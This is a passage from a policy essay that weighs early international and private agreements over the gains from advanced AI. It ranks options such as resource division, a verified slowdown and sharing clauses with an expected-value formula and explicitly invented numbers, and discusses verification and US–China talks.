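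Letting a later judge void an agreement is the only safeguard aimed directly at bad reasoning. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are grossly unfair, but poor judgement alone isn't usually enough. Moorhouse imagines broader grounds for release, which AI systems would help apply. Alternatively, both parties could name a future model that may cancel the deal if it finds that they conceived it badly. As with bets on moral questions, losers would be tempted to use such a clause to escape a fair result. One protection would be to show the judge only what the parties knew when they signed, though some outcomes, such as whether humanity had colonised the galaxy, might be hard to hide.

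Annie would still gain from her deal with Bob as long as he wrongly escaped his payment of 30 units less than 73% of the time. If he had promised her only 10, the limit would be 20%. A judge can't restore resources that someone has already used up, so voiding a deal works best while the stake is in escrow.

Allowing a treaty between great powers to be voided could be dangerous. Voiding it would restart the race between them, which the leading country would want once it expected to win. That country would therefore have a strong incentive to claim that the treaty had been a mistake. Governments would do better to let a judge adjust the details but not the basic division.

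Limits on how resources are used would protect outsiders more than signatories. A rule could forbid using resources acquired through an early deal to build weapons or seriously harm others, but it wouldn't protect a signatory from a bad bargain or stop wealth from concentrating. States have accepted such limits before, including bans on military bases in Antarctica and nuclear weapons in orbit. But a long list of forbidden uses would lock in present views about what counts as harm, which was the original objection to committing early. Moorhouse also suggests that early deals could settle only who owns resources and leave plans for using them until later.

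Expiry dates come closest to answering Jefferson's complaint, and the 20 years that Moorhouse suggests for a first treaty is almost exactly Jefferson's figure. They would suit treaties between states better than bets by individuals, which normally pay out only once. But fixed-term treaties can break down as the end approaches, and an expiry date can't undo a decisive lead that one country gained during the term.

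## Which agreements to pursue first

The most valuable agreement may be the wrong one to work on if nobody can bring it about, or if it would collapse soon after the signing. A foundation or foreign ministry deciding where to put its effort could estimate the value of working on each agreement like this:

Value of effort = a × [h × G − (1 − h) × L]

Here a is how much the effort raises the chance that the parties sign, h is the chance that the agreement then holds, G is its gain over having no deal, and L is the harm if it breaks down. An agreement that holds can also do harm, for example by permanently shutting other countries out of space. That harm counts against G, which may then be negative.

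### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a foundation can afford one campaign, either for a division of future resources between the United States and China or for a verified slowdown. Let 100 stand for the best feasible future and 0 for human extinction. Every input in this table is made up.

| | Division | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance that the parties sign (a) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the deal holds (h) | 30% | 40% |
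| Gain if it holds (G) | 20 | 10 |
| Harm if it breaks down (L) | 5 | 4 |
| Value of a signed deal | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Value of the campaign | 0.0025 | 0.0080 |

Campaigning for a slowdown agreement is worth about three times as much to the foundation as campaigning for a division agreement. A division agreement would be worth more if signed, but the foundation's campaign is five times as likely to decide whether a slowdown agreement is signed.

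The ranking is most sensitive to the slowdown's chance of holding. If that chance were below 32% instead of 40%, the division campaign would be the better choice, and below about 29% a slowdown would do more harm than good. The division campaign would also be better if a division had more than a 52% chance of holding, or if the foundation could raise the chance of a signature by more than 0.32 percentage points. Nobody can reliably distinguish between an influence of 0.1 and 0.32 points on two governments, so a ranking that rests on that input alone deserves little trust.

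### The candidates compared

| Agreement | Parties | Source of gain | Ceiling on gain | What must be enforced | When the chance closes | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of resources | US and China | Both dislike the gamble | 50 times the value of racing for each side, with an even split at even odds; nothing if states are risk-neutral | The winner's restraint, permanently | When one side is almost sure to win | A secret breakaway, or a permanent carve-up that excludes everyone else |
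| Joint AI project | US and China, or the US and its allies | Neither side has a lead to exploit | The cost of the race, plus a secure share of the proceeds | Custody of the weights; no secret rival project | When one side no longer needs the other | One owner seizes the model, or both share one fatal mistake |
| Restraint for benefits | A leader and the countries behind it | Fewer accidents; cheaper access to AI | The cost of the race | The leader's promise to keep sharing | When the leader no longer fears its rivals | The laggard gives up its programme and the leader stops sharing |
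| Verified slowdown or ban | US and China, then every country with enough chips | Lower risk of catastrophe | All the danger that racing adds | Limits on training, and perhaps on research | When the dangerous systems exist | Collapse after years of building more computers |
| Insurance against a small future | People, firms, perhaps small states | One party minds risk less | Whatever the insurer would still own in a small future | Payment out of a future windfall | When the size of the total is known | Someone loses wealth she can never earn back |
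| Morally motivated trades and bets | People and charities | Each party values resources more in a different case | Double between equals; tenfold in a large market if the important case has a 10% chance | Payment and, for moral questions, a fair verdict | When the parties can predict the answer | A biased verdict moves a fortune to the wrong side |
| Incident channel and shared testing methods | US and China | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings | Small, since the race goes on | Very little | It stays open, but is worth most before a crisis | False reassurance |

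The agreements with the largest potential benefits are mostly the hardest to enforce. An agreement to maintain an incident channel is easy to keep because it requires very little of the countries that sign it.

### Who would put what first

In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse guesses that resource-sharing deals between great powers are the "most promising, albeit least tractable". Morally motivated deals come next, and he considers them relatively safe when people stake wealth they already own, but riskier when they promise future income or political influence. He suggests modest first steps, such as private institutions committing to honour small deals and diplomats developing frameworks for sharing resources.

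In the formula, high value raises an agreement's priority and low tractability lowers it, and Moorhouse gives no numbers to show which matters more. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the two countries share an interest in human survival but that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. A division of resources is entirely about relative gains, so diplomats who began with it would start where agreement is hardest.

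Others put survival first. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, reposted it and wrote that Congress's top priority must be to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Ansari did not mention dividing the gains. Michael Dickens, in his reply to OscarD, explicitly put safety first and the system's aims second.

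An American ban would not achieve this alone. Scher and colleagues, who favour a ban, estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deeper reply is that the value of surviving depends on what the survivors do. The example gave a slowdown a gain of 10, which is right if it cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and the survivors then make full use of the future. MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than a tenth of what it could. If he is right, that reduction in risk is worth at most 1 unit, and the harm from a collapse shrinks in proportion. The slowdown campaign is then worth 0.0008, less than the division campaign.

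Supporters of a slowdown can answer that the gain of 20 from a division now looks much too high, since the division would have to roughly triple the value of a surviving future. If a division added only 2 units, and its harm shrank in proportion, a campaign for it would be worth 0.00025 and the slowdown would be ahead again. The dispute is therefore partly about whether two rival blocs would govern much better than a single victor, which nobody has shown.

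OscarD would put joint development first, and considers a single superintelligence built by both countries the most valuable early deal. It scores highly on G because it could end the rivalry as well as the race. But both governments would have to trust each other with the most dangerous technology at the start, so a is tiny. Dickens's reply applies here too, since governments that trusted each other that much could probably manage a pause. By October 2026, Peter Salib, who proposed the joint laboratory with Simon Goldstein in 2025, was writing about a less demanding agreement to pace AI development.

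Many observers of the talks expect only small steps. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that the regimes for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical measures. Governments with very different politics now share concerns about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. They could begin with tests before release and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

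The Antarctic and Outer Space Treaties are exceptions to this rule, since they settled the main question of sovereignty at once, although little was at stake in either. Timing is a bigger problem for this approach, because Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't limit their missiles until 1972, and an intelligence explosion might not allow nine years between steps. Still, the two governments have moved only on small steps. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" was a departure for him, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but neither government has said what the guardrails will contain or when negotiations will start. Frudd reports that Trump is open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", which a real slowdown probably would do.

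### Should the favourite share?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is among those who see no reason to share. Frudd reports that he told CNBC on 20 November, "Obviously the U.S. is ahead," and "we must stay ahead". He argued that American laboratories at the frontier are the country's best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Brundage and Werner reply that the United States cannot remain the only leader in AI. China has plenty of skilled engineers and mainly lacks computing power, which export controls can only delay. Returns to scale also diminish, so ten times the computing power yields much less than ten times the performance. They wrote in April 2025, when the gap between the two countries seemed to be closing, but some later measures show it holding steady or growing. Their argument also doesn't rule out a decisive lead during an intelligence explosion. If they are right that both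 countries will end up with very powerful AI, the case for a safety agreement is stronger, but a division is less urgent because neither side would expect to lose everything.

A better reply is that a deal could benefit the United States even if it is likely to win. Suppose its chance is 90%, and China offers to settle for 1% of future resources. The United States would be guaranteed 9,900 of Moorhouse's 10,000 units, against an average of about 9,000 from racing. Even a government that didn't mind risk should accept, and China would receive 100 units when its minimum is 2.5. Only a government more than 99% sure of victory, or one that wants total supremacy for its own sake, would refuse. This argument assumes that both sides would keep the deal, and it doesn't answer Bessent's point about defence, but a 99–1 division wouldn't require the United States to give up its lead.

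### One inspection system for several agreements

A register of AI chips would help with almost every agreement between the two governments. Inspectors would need one to keep two countries growing in step, to enforce a cap on training, or to split the hardware of a joint laboratory. Brundage and Werner also expect verification to rely on tracking computing power, and suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, but it came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it.

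The agreements need some of the same tools, but not all of them. A division requires inspectors to know how much computing power each side has, while a slowdown also requires them to know what the chips are doing. GCSP's article favours extra scrutiny for models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations, but the draft treaty against superintelligence bans training runs above 10^24. An inspection system built for the looser rule would miss runs a hundred times larger than the ban allows. Deals between individuals need courts, escrow and trusted arbiters instead, so legislators can work on them without taking diplomats away from the talks.

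The formula gives a strong reason to start with verification. A campaign matters only in the rare cases where it tips two governments into signing, while a better inspection method helps however the deal came about. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. If a slowdown has a 10% chance of being signed anyway, raising its chance of holding by a single percentage point is worth

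0.10 × 0.01 × (10 + 4) = 0.014

which is almost twice the value of the whole slowdown campaign. The same point added to a division that had a 1% chance of being signed would be worth 0.0025, as much as the campaign for one. These numbers inherit all the guesswork of the example, and inspection equipment might turn out to be harder to improve than a single point suggests. But the advantage doesn't depend on knowing which agreement the governments will eventually choose.

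### Would talk of dividing power spoil the safety talks?

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues against any package deal. She wants each side to learn enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She also wants the talks kept separate from economic competition. Beijing is already wary, and a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

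Modest talks on AI have so far continued despite rivalry between the US and China. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and in the same week that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, The Straits Times reported. But neither government had to give up anything important, so this is little evidence of how an agreement requiring larger concessions would fare.

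In the invented example, the division campaign is worth 0.0025 and a signed slowdown is worth 1.6. If campaigning for a division made a slowdown 0.16 percentage points less likely, it would do more harm than good. That margin is very small, and the idea could let American politicians accuse safety negotiators of giving away the future. Researchers could work out the terms of a division in unofficial meetings, as scientists from both sides of the Cold War did with arms control, and keep the idea out of the official dialogue for now.

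One part of the agreement, the promise that the loser will keep something, may be worth raising earlier. Brundage and Werner argue that Chinese leaders will take more precautions if they don't see American AI as a threat to their rule, and that the United States should reassure them. Such a promise is more concrete than a statement of good intentions.

### Can a safety agreement last without a sharing clause?

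Narrow agreements can last. Nobody gains by cheating on an incident channel, and the Washington–Moscow hotline has outlasted the Soviet Union. A slowdown agreement is different because it restrains countries that still want to win the AI race. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also confirm China's fear of containment.

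Moorhouse's model suggests how much a sharing clause could help. Suppose China has a 10% chance of winning an unrestrained race, and the race has a 20% chance of ruining both countries. A slowdown removes the risk of ruin and leaves China's chance of winning at 10%. If China cheats undetected, it catches up with the other country, but the risk of ruin returns. If it is caught, the original race resumes. The table gives China's expected score, on a scale where 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0, and assumes that China forfeits any guaranteed share if it cheats.

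| China's choice | No sharing clause | Loser keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the slowdown | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Cheat and draw level unnoticed | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Cheat and get caught | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Without a clause guaranteeing the loser a hundredth, China gains by cheating if it has even a 6% chance of going undetected. If China is sure the clause will be honored, it does better by complying even when cheating is certain to go undetected. With a 50% chance of going undetected, it should still comply if it is at least 31% confident that a victorious United States would honor the clause. The clause also raises the American score from 3.6 to 3.8, because the United States might be the loser.

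A clause this small would be much quicker to negotiate than a full division, so adding it to a slowdown agreement needn't cause the delay that combining two large treaties would. But it works only if Beijing cares about how much it will have rather than where it ranks. Salib argues that China would refuse to stay behind, and a guaranteed 1% share would leave it behind. If China does care about rank, the agreement would have to let it catch up, as Plan A does, though Friedman doubts that Washington would agree to that.

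A ban on superintelligence would partly avoid this problem, because there would be no winner while it lasted. The United States would keep its lead in ordinary AI, though that lead would matter less if neither side could turn it into dominance. But the ban would have to be nearly permanent, or the question of who comes second would return when it ended.
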